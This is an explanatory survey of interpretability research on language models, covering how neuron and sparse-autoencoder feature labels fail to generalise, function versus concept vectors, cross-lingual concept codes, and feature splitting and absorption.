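The sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly had a different theme in each dataset. Among questions from the website Quora, they were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described events on particular dates, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In novels, they described people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something. Someone who had seen the top sentences from only one dataset could have confidently given the neuron a label that did not fit the other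 two.

To find out how common this is, the researchers asked pairs of people to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether a set contained the top sentences for some direction or randomly selected ones. Both people found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of randomly selected sentences. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

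In AlexNet, Bau and colleagues found far fewer concept detectors among random directions than among the network's units. But in BERT's last layer, random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons, so a clear pattern in a direction's top ten sentences is no evidence that the direction has a special role in the network.

Bolukbasi and colleagues say the illusion arises mainly because each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and sentences on similar topics lie close together within a region. The ten sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to lie near each other and resemble one another. Suppose, for example, that questions about songs lie at (3, 0) and sentences about wartime dates at (0, 3). Both have a dot product of 3 with the direction (1, 1). This direction will seem to represent songs in a dataset with many questions about songs and no sentences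 about wars, and wars in a dataset with the opposite mix.

They also found some directions that kept their meaning across datasets. They divided each dataset's sentences into five groups by how strongly the sentences activated a neuron, and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. In a single dataset, this would happen by chance for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs. It happened for 23% to 30% of pairs, depending on the dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce, but most of the relations found in one dataset didn't hold in all four. The words with the most stable relations included "can", "is" and "was", which have little to do with the topics that people had noticed in the top sentences.

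### Coffee and coffins

Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would find more dependable units than BERT's neurons. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested some features from public autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, which have about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. Another language model had labeled the features after reading texts that activated them.

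The label "mentions of coffee and related terms" was accurate for a feature in layer 18. The feature was active on words for coffee in English, German and Japanese, and when the researchers strengthened it, the model named coffee instead of a margarita as its favourite drink.

A feature in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" was active on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and had the model continue a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words like "casket". Another feature, supposedly for drinks such as wine and coffee, was inactive on the word "coffee" by itself but active on "cup of poison". A third, supposedly for "exposure to hazards or influential experiences", was also active on text about a photographer adjusting the exposure of a picture.

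The usual check on such labels, which tests whether a label predicts the feature's activity on more samples of text, would easily miss these mistakes. If "coff" occurs in "coffee" 95 times out of 100, a label that mentions only coffee will be right about nearly all of them, and the mistake will show up only in texts with other words, such as "coffin".

Ronge and colleagues picked examples to illustrate problems and don't estimate how many labels are wrong. Their coffin example is also evidence more against the feature's label than against the feature itself, because the feature's activity and its effect on the output both followed the letters "coff". A label that named those letters would have predicted both. Bolukbasi and colleagues, by contrast, offer no single label for neuron 221 that fits all their datasets.

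### Changing the format

A new dataset differs from the old one in many ways at once. A more controlled test keeps the concept the same and changes only how the input presents it. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, define abstraction in these terms. A network's code *f* for a concept is abstract if

*f*(*t*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)

for every input *x* that expresses the concept and every change *t* that preserves it, such as translating the input or turning it into a multiple-choice question.

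They began with function vectors, which other researchers had introduced. To find one, researchers start with prompts that give a few examples of a relation, such as "hot → cold" and "big → small", followed by a new word. They then scramble the examples so that they no longer show the relation, and copy in activations from the original prompts, one attention head at a time. (Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between positions in the text.) The function vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads that do most to restore the right answer. Adding the function vector for antonyms while a model processes "fast:" can make it answer "slow", even with no examples in the prompt.

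Opiełka and colleagues also chose heads by comparing each head's outputs for every pair of prompts. They picked the heads whose outputs were most alike when two prompts shared a relation, whatever the prompts' format. They call the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector.

A larger follow-up, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026), compared the two kinds of vector in four models. It used seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms and plurals, and three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. For a given relation, the function vector from open questions was nearly at right angles to the one from multiple-choice questions, while the concept vectors were much more alike. The two methods also ranked different heads highest. In each model, at most four heads were in the top 20 for both.

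The researchers then mixed antonyms with English-to-French translations in a single prompt, so that the right continuation of "salty" could be either "sweet" or the French "salé". Left alone, Llama 3.1 70B gave the French word 49% and "sweet" 2%. This table shows which token gained the most probability, in percentage points, when they added an antonym vector from each format:

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
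|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", 56 | "sweet", 49 |
| Open questions in French | "su" (the start of a French word), 31 | "sweet", 54 |
| Multiple-choice questions | an opening bracket, 53 | "sweet", 35 |

The multiple-choice function vector made the model start an answer in the form "(a)", even though the prompt offered no choices. "Antonym in a multiple-choice question" would be a more accurate label for the vector than "antonym".

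The concept vectors are more general, partly because the researchers chose heads whose outputs were alike across these three formats. Similarity across those formats therefore doesn't show what would happen in a fourth. The steering results are better evidence because they come from separate prompts, though the concept vectors usually had smaller effects than function vectors taken from the matching format. In the 2025 study, neither kind of vector had much effect when it came from multiple-choice questions. When the prompt contained no examples, the 70B model answered correctly 58% of the time with function vectors and 2% with concept vectors, so a concept vector seems able to strengthen a relation already in the prompt but not to introduce one.

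Some relations may have no general code. Opiełka and colleagues scored each head by how closely the similarities between its outputs followed the relation. The best score was 0.75 for relations such as antonym, but only 0.16 for "previous" and "next". Yet the 70B model answered 98% of questions correctly about what comes before or after an item in a familiar list, such as the days of the week. When it had to continue strings of letters, it got only 35% right with the normal alphabet, 10% with a lightly shuffled one and none with a heavily shuffled one. We would expect these results if the model had memorised particular sequences and had no general code for "next". But the researchers acknowledge that they could have missed a non-linear code. For example, if a model finds the next day by moving around a circle of weekdays, its activations change in a different direction for each day.

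### Changing the language

Translation is a particularly useful test because it replaces nearly all the words while keeping the meaning. Lindsey and colleagues found features that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses across languages. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) used interventions to test whether language and concept can vary separately.

Researchers gave Llama 2 7B two translation prompts. One asked it to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the other asked it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the activations at the last token of the first prompt into the same layer of the second, and repeated this for each layer and for 200 pairs of prompts. Copying from the first twelve layers had little effect, and the model still answered with the Chinese for "lemon". With the next few layers, up to about layer 16, it gave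 the Italian for "lemon", and after that it gave the Italian for "book". The model therefore determines the output language at an earlier layer than the concept.

This order fits two explanations. The model may have one code for "book" and a separate code for the language, or it may have a different code for "book" in each language and convert between them. To decide between these, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for a concept over several input languages and had the model translate the average. If the codes had nothing in common, the average should have been a useless mixture. But the model translated it better than it translated the activations from one language. They report similar findings in other models with 2 billion to 70 billion parameters, and say that a model could also write a definition from an average.

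Smolensky's coffee example showed that an average can hide a family of different patterns. But here the model had to use the average, so the languages must share something that its later layers rely on. This is stronger evidence of a common code than a probe could give, but it doesn't show that the codes are identical or that the concept is independent of the task. Dumas and colleagues mention work on factual questions by Fierro and others, which also found that models handle much of the task in the same way for every language, but with the concept and the language appearing in the opposite order. Gurnee and colleagues' swap from "Spanish" to "French" worked for one task but not for another.

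### Predicting when a model will be right

These experiments test whether a concept's code stays the same on new inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, ask whether knowing the code helps to predict what a model will do on those inputs. Geiger and colleagues want this kind of prediction from a good explanation.

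In one of the five tasks, the model must decide whether an item's price lies between a lower and an upper limit. The right algorithm checks whether the price is above the first and below the second. The researchers used distributed alignment search with linear maps to find the directions that carry the algorithm's variables on ordinary prompts. Then they changed a detail that shouldn't matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. This made the model less accurate, and they wanted to know which of its answers to trust.

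Their most successful method is counterfactual simulation:

1. Run the model on a lira prompt and note its answer, say "yes".
2. Take the values of the algorithm's variables from that run.
3. Put those values into runs on several dollar prompts whose answers are already known, and leave the other activations alone.
4. Average the probability that the model now gives to "yes".

If the average is high, the answer probably came through the algorithm's variables, so it is more likely to be correct. If the average is low, the answer depended on something else in the lira prompt.

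Huang and colleagues measured each method's success by the probability that it scores a random correct answer higher than a random wrong one. On ordinary prompts, methods based on the algorithm's variables did about as well as the model's own confidence, or slightly better. On changed prompts, they did significantly better than the alternatives, which included probes trained on activations from parts of the network chosen without knowledge of the algorithm. Counterfactual simulation improved the average by 13.84% over earlier methods.

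This is good support for Geiger and colleagues' reply to the triviality argument, because a map that only stored answers should fail on lira signs. But the method is useful only because the model sometimes stops relying on the variables. A claim that some directions carry "above the lower limit" can therefore be true for most dollar prompts and false for many lira ones. The researchers also started from algorithms that others had proposed and verified, and for some tasks they knew only part of the mechanism.

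### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest rung covers associations, such as a unit being active when the input mentions coffee. The second covers the effects of interventions. The highest covers what would have happened on a particular input if an activation had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on the next.

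Most labels for features rest on associations. Even when a label predicts a feature's activity on new text, that is only an association, and Joshi and colleagues note that such labels can score well even on random structure. Researchers who say that a feature *corresponds* to the concept in its label are claiming more than this evidence supports.

Intervention results can also be misleading on new inputs, because disabling one part of a system can affect other parts. Hu and colleagues give an example from songbirds. Temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but permanent damage to the region disrupts it only for a while. The temporary silencing exaggerates what the region does because it also upsets other regions. In language models, when researchers disable an attention head, later parts of the model partly compensate, by different amounts on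 different inputs. Disabling the head could therefore have a smaller effect on a new input even if the head plays exactly the same role there.

Moving up the ladder doesn't by itself extend a claim to new inputs. For that, we need some reason to think that whatever has changed makes no difference:

| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The ten inputs that most activate a unit | These ten inputs have something in common |
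| A random sample from one source | How often the unit is active on other inputs from that source |
| The same activity in several languages or formats | The unit responds to the concept across those languages or formats |
| An intervention that changes the output | The unit affects the output under the conditions of the test |
| A variable found on some inputs that also works on others | The algorithm describes the network on both sets of inputs |

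Weights can also justify predictions about new inputs, because they are the same for every input. For example, Olah and colleagues' account of a curve detector's weights gave them reason to expect that the detector would detect curves in pictures they had never tried.

Collecting more inputs doesn't always help, because they also need to vary in the right ways. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sentiment and topic. If the two always change together in the data, nobody can tell from it which one a unit follows. Similarly, if a unit labelled "coffee" also responds to texts about funerals, testing it on more texts about coffee won't reveal that the label is wrong.

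The unit that generalises may also differ from the one a researcher started with. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of neuron, feature or circuit as a hypothesis. They cite evidence that the algorithm behind a behaviour can stay much the same during training while the parts that carry it out change. They also cite a study in which separately trained sparse autoencoders found different individual features, but those features occupied largely the same subspaces (a subspace is all the combinations of some set of directions). In that case, a claim about the subspace would hold for another autoencoder even though a claim about one feature would not.

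### Consequences for the five views

The BERT results favour the input-distribution view, since a report of neuron 221's top sentences would have been accurate if it had named their dataset. But that view gives no reason to expect an antonym vector from French prompts to produce English antonyms, or an average over several languages to help a model translate. Both worked, so researchers can sometimes predict more than a record of past inputs would justify.

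These successes support the idea that networks learn general directions, but they also make it harder to claim that each concept has a single direction. Models have one direction that strongly pushes them to produce antonyms in a particular format, and another that tracks the antonym relation across formats but affects the answer less. A theory that bases a direction's content on how the model uses it would assign narrower content to the first, because the model also produces features of the format, such as brackets or French words. Any conclusion about the second should be more tentative. Opiełka and colleagues leave open whether the heads behind the concept vectors detect a relation that other heads then apply, or are only a backup that models rarely need.

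Huang and colleagues' results support the view that ties concepts to algorithms, provided that its defenders say which inputs a claim covers. The function vectors fit Smolensky's view that labels are approximate, because the vectors for "antonym" in an open question and in a multiple-choice question overlap about as little as his patterns for coffee in a cup and coffee on a tree. Dumas and colleagues' averages are harder to reconcile with his view, since a model that used a different pattern for "book" in every language shouldn't translate better from an average of those patterns.

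## Are features found at one level of generality?

The averages that Dumas and colleagues took over several languages suggest that a language model has a general code for "book". They don't show whether the model also has codes for "paperback" and "printed object", or whether any of the three is a basic unit. If features belong to the network, a good method should find them at a level of generality that the researchers didn't set. If the level changes whenever researchers change a setting, the researchers have at least partly chosen it.

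Sparse autoencoders are a natural test because researchers choose how many directions to look for but not which concepts. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls these directions "latents" and reserves "feature" for what the network itself represents. This distinction lets us ask whether an autoencoder's latents match the network's features.

### Feature splitting

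*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an example that Bricken and other researchers found in 2023. A small autoencoder had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of ordinary characters. A larger autoencoder had three base64 latents, one active on letters, one on digits and one on stretches that encode plain text. Researchers call this feature splitting.

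The sparsity penalty helps to explain why a general latent can disappear in a larger autoencoder. Suppose a small autoencoder has one latent for all punctuation marks. That latent can't distinguish a comma from a question mark, so the reconstruction is slightly wrong for both. A larger autoencoder could keep this latent and add one for each mark, but every comma would then activate two latents and add to the penalty twice. The penalty is lower if a single comma latent has a direction that already includes whatever all punctuation marks share, so the general latent can disappear. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that the model may still use the general concept.

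Splitting isn't necessarily a problem. In one autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". They note that either one latent or two could be more useful, depending on the context. Someone who thinks features belong to the network itself could also accept splitting, by comparing a larger autoencoder to a microscope with higher magnification. But then the narrow latents should fit inside the broad ones, and the broad latents that remain should still be accurate.

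### Feature absorption

Chanin and colleagues found that broad latents often aren't accurate. They asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letters of words and looked for latents that tracked each letter. One latent in the third layer seemed to track words starting with S, but it didn't activate on "short". A latent for variants of "short" activated instead.

The researchers then set latents to zero to see which ones the model relied on to spell "short". The "short" latent had by far the largest effect, but the effect was no longer significant if they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction before setting it to zero. For this word, the narrow "short" latent supplied the "starts with S" information in place of the broad latent. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

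A simplified example shows why training produces it. Let *s* be the network's direction for "starts with S" and *q* its direction for "short", each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. Ignoring everything else about the words, the activations are *s* for "snake" and *s* + *q* for "short". An autoencoder with two latents can reconstruct both words in either of these ways:

| | Latent 1 adds | Latent 2 adds | Active on "snake" | Active on "short" |
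|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | *s* | *q* | latent 1 | latents 1 and 2 |
| Absorption | *s* | *s* + *q* | latent 1 | latent 2 |

1. Both solutions reconstruct the two words perfectly, so the squared error is zero.
2. With separate features, "short" activates two latents with a value of 1 each. The penalty is 2λ, where λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty.
3. With absorption, latent 1 reads the direction *s* − *q* instead of *s*. Its value is still 1 for "snake", but for "short" it is 1 − 1 = 0.
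4. Only latent 2 is then active on "short", so the penalty is λ.
5. The penalty for "snake" is λ in both cases, so absorption has the lower loss if "short" ever occurs.

Chanin and colleagues prove that the penalty falls steadily as absorption increases from none to complete. Their proof doesn't limit the length of the latents' directions. If researchers fix the length at 1, as they usually do, latent 2 must have a value of √2 to add *s* + *q*. The penalty for "short" is then 1.41λ, which is still lower than it would be without absorption.

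The researchers also trained autoencoders with exactly four latents on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the broader feature did not activate if the narrower feature was present. This latent was also partly suppressed when the hierarchy wasn't strict. When the narrower feature occurred without the broader one 5% of the time, the broader feature's latent was still only two-thirds as active on inputs that had both.

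Absorption appeared in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was more common in larger autoencoders and in those with fewer active latents. This weakens sparse autoencoders as evidence on either side of this question. The artificial data had a definite set of features, and the method identified them incorrectly even with the right number of latents. So a real network may have a stable level of generality even if autoencoders fail to find one.

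### Comparing autoencoders of different sizes

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, which means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They trained eight autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. To test completeness, they added a latent from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error, a method they call stitching. If the error fell, the latent carried information the smaller autoencoder lacked. If it rose, the smaller autoencoder already had that information, and the reconstruction now included it twice.

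Adding latents from the larger autoencoder to the smaller one usually reduced its error if their directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction already there. (Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for directions at right angles.) The autoencoder with 1,536 latents had 657 such latents when compared with the one with 768, and adding them all cut the smaller autoencoder's error by almost 10%. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure". The smaller autoencoder therefore missed some features, rather than representing all of them more coarsely.

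Most other latents in the larger autoencoders resembled ones in the smaller autoencoders, but some resembled several at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six latents, two of which are active on a blue square. A larger one can learn nine, one for each combination of colour and shape, so that only one is active at a time. These combinations come from the autoencoder, whereas Olah's imaginary network itself had a neuron for every combination.

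To test whether latents can be broken down into parts, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. This "meta-autoencoder" rebuilt each of 49,152 directions from a set of 2,304, using about four at a time. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein down into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, another language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts were also similar to the latents of a small autoencoder trained directly on GPT-2.

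These results count against the microscope comparison, though the evidence about whether latents are atomic is weaker than the evidence about whether the set of them is complete. The meta-autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts it found don't fully account for an Einstein latent. The researchers also chose its size and gave it a sparsity penalty, so those parts may not be atomic either. And a narrow concept could be a genuine unit of the network while sharing components with broader ones.

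Between two autoencoders of the *same* size, 94% of latents had close counterparts, though the study of subspaces that Hu and colleagues cite found less agreement between individual features. The results are therefore not arbitrary, but they depend on the autoencoder's size, which researchers choose. Leask and colleagues call this choice subjective and recommend trying several sizes to see which suits the task.

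### Learning several levels at once

Bussmann and colleagues think the problem comes from how researchers train autoencoders. They designed Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, in which smaller sets of latents sit inside larger ones. Each set has to reconstruct the activations using only its own latents, and training minimises the sum of their reconstruction errors.

This makes absorption increase the reconstruction error. Suppose the smallest set contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. If the "starts with S" latent is active on "short", the small set reconstructs only the *s* in *s* + *q*, with a squared error of 1. If it is inactive, the small set reconstructs nothing and the error is 2. The extra error outweighs the reduction in the penalty unless λ is large.

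The researchers trained such an autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents and four smaller sets inside it, the smallest with 2,048. They compared it with a standard autoencoder, with an average of 40 latents active on each token in both:

| | Standard | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed for each first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance in the activations explained | 72% | 70% |

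In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary autoencoder with 300 latents had one latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an autoencoder with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents had a latent for "Lily" and another for female names in general, which also activated on "Lily".

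So looking for sparse features doesn't have to cause absorption, and one autoencoder can contain both broad and narrow latents. But the researchers still set the sizes of the nested sets, and a concept's place in them may depend on how much it reduces the error as well as how general it is. A very common word could be included in the smallest set before a rare category is. They also tried drawing the sizes at random during training, which worked slightly less well on Gemma but recovered the true hierarchy in artificial data. That is better evidence that the method discovers levels of generality, since nobody had set the boundaries between levels in advance.

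### Animals, mammals and dogs

Perhaps the network represents the whole hierarchy, so there is no need to pick one level. Park and colleagues propose something like this in a later paper, and Nava and Wyart (2026) explain the reasoning in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. Steering a model from "bird" to "fish" should change which kind of animal it talks about without changing the probability that it talks about an animal. That works if the direction for a narrower concept is the direction for the broader one plus a refinement at right angles to it.

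Here is a made-up example with three numbers:

| Concept | Code | Value along "animal" | Value along "mammal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| mammal | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| dog | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| cat | (1, 1, −1) | 1 | 2 |
| bird | (1, −1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The difference between "mammal" and "animal" is (0, 1, 0), which is at right angles to "animal". The difference between "dog" and "mammal" is (0, 0, 1), which is at right angles to "mammal". Changing "dog" to "cat" alters only the last number, so the values along "animal" and "mammal" stay the same.

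If a network works like this, then whenever it represents a dog it also represents a mammal and an animal. Like the code for "dog", the absorbing latent for "short" adds the broader feature plus a refinement, *s* + *q*. So the narrow latent's direction may be fine, and the fault is that the broad latent doesn't activate alongside it.

The evidence that real models have this geometry is mixed. The critique mentioned earlier found the same right angles in places where, under the theory, they shouldn't appear. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) adds that Park and colleagues again looked only at the model's last step, and that their method works only for single-token concepts, so it can't test, for instance, whether Babe Ruth falls under "baseball player".

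Nava and Wyart argue that a hierarchical geometry would appear even if nothing in the model were specifically for handling hierarchies. They start from the observation that words close together in WordNet, a database that links English words by relations such as "a bird is an animal", tend to occur near each other in text. Take four words and suppose that each has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the other word in its branch, and 0.2 with the words in the other branch. The main patterns in this table of similarities (its eigenvectors) are:

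| Pattern | Flower | Tree | Bird | Fish | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Plants against animals | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1.1 |
| Flower against tree | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bird against fish | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

To get the strength of "plants against animals", we multiply flower's similarity to each word by that word's number in the pattern and add the results: 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.1. The broad split is stronger than the narrow ones whenever words in the same branch are more similar than words in different branches. Nava and Wyart proved a general version of this for regular trees. They found the predicted order in word2vec, an older method that gives each word a list of numbers based on the words around it, and in the lists that Gemma 2B uses for its output words.

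A network can still use a structure that comes from word statistics. The circle of weekdays probably comes from them too, and moving along it changed Llama's answers in the right order. But Nava and Wyart's result makes the geometry weaker evidence that a model uses categories such as "mammal", since word2vec has the same geometry.

The two narrow patterns in the table are equally strong, so any mixture of them fits the similarities just as well, including one that sets flowers and birds against trees and fish. In this idealised case, the statistics determine how broad each split is but don't single out "bird against fish" as a unit. Nava and Wyart also used WordNet to choose the words, so they tested whether the geometry matches a hierarchy that people had already written down.

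### Measuring how much context a latent depends on

In *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) propose a way to score how abstract each latent is without relying on human categories. They reason that a latent for a particular word should depend on one or two tokens, while an abstract one should depend on a longer stretch of text.

They take the 32 places in a dataset where a latent is most active, along with the text leading up to each, for a total of 128 tokens. Let *z* be the latent's activation at the last token, and *x*ₜ the list of numbers with which the model first represents the token at position *t*. The influence of that token is

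*J*(*t*) = ‖∂*z*/∂*x*ₜ‖²

which measures how much a small change to the token's numbers would change the latent's activation. Dividing each influence by the total gives shares *p*(*t*) that add up to 1. The latent's nonlocality is the entropy of these shares, averaged over the 32 places:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*t*) log₂ *p*(*t*)

*H* is 0 bits if a single token has all the influence, 3 bits if eight tokens share it equally, and 7 bits if all 128 do.

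In a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a latent for people named Robert scored 0.98 bits and one for expressions of uncertainty scored 5.09. The ranking of latents was roughly the same on encyclopedia articles, maths problems and computer code, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.92 in the layers tested. The rankings were less stable in Llama 3 8B.

The researchers compared nonlocality with two tests that others had designed for latents associated with reasoning. In the first, they inserted the words most associated with a latent into unrelated passages. Latents that these words could activate tended to have lower nonlocality, with correlations of −0.39 to −0.46. In the second, they checked whether a latent stayed active when they reworded a passage, which had a correlation of only 0.27 with nonlocality.

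Nonlocality was more useful for exposing a misleading interpretation. Other researchers had proposed a way to select latents that help a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. Lin and colleagues reproduced the method and found that 21 of the 25 selected latents had a nonlocality of zero, because they were active almost only on the first token of a prompt. Steering with those 21 raised the share of attacks the model resisted from 51% to 91%, while steering with the four that depended on content resulted in 50%. It would therefore be wrong to say that the effective latents recognise harmful intent.

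But a feature can depend on a lot of context without being general. Gurnee and colleagues' "spider" direction became active on "the animal that spins webs", where "spider" has to be inferred from several words. A latent that responded to the word "animal" in that prompt would probably have lower nonlocality, although "animal" is the more general concept.

Lin and colleagues similarly found latents described in nearly the same way as the uncertainty latent, as "conditional language" that indicates possibilities, but one of them scored only 1.44 bits. They suggest that two latents could both concern beauty, with one active on the word itself and the other on a description of a beautiful scene. So nonlocality measures how far a latent is from the surface of the text, and we can learn little from it about whether the latent's content is "dog" or "animal". It also applies to latents the autoencoder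 has already produced, so we can't use it to determine whether the autoencoder has divided the activations in the right places.

### What researchers discover and what they choose

The evidence suggests that current methods don't recover a single list of features at one level of generality. This doesn't mean researchers can read any level into a network. In the first-letter experiments, the same activations contained information about one word and about a whole class of words. The model would have contained both regardless of the size of the autoencoder, but the researchers chose how to divide this information into units.

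A better method could still change this conclusion, but it would have to find the same units at every size. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist. Bussmann and colleagues report that their autoencoders' scores on most tests held steady or improved as they increased the number of latents, but this doesn't show that the latents themselves stayed the same.

Interventions can sometimes show which level of generality matters for a particular task. When Gemma spelled "short", it relied on the part of the "short" latent that matched the general direction for words starting with S. Spelling therefore depended on the broad feature, even though the autoencoder included it in a latent for a single word. To give the opposite of "short", the model would presumably rely on the rest of that latent.
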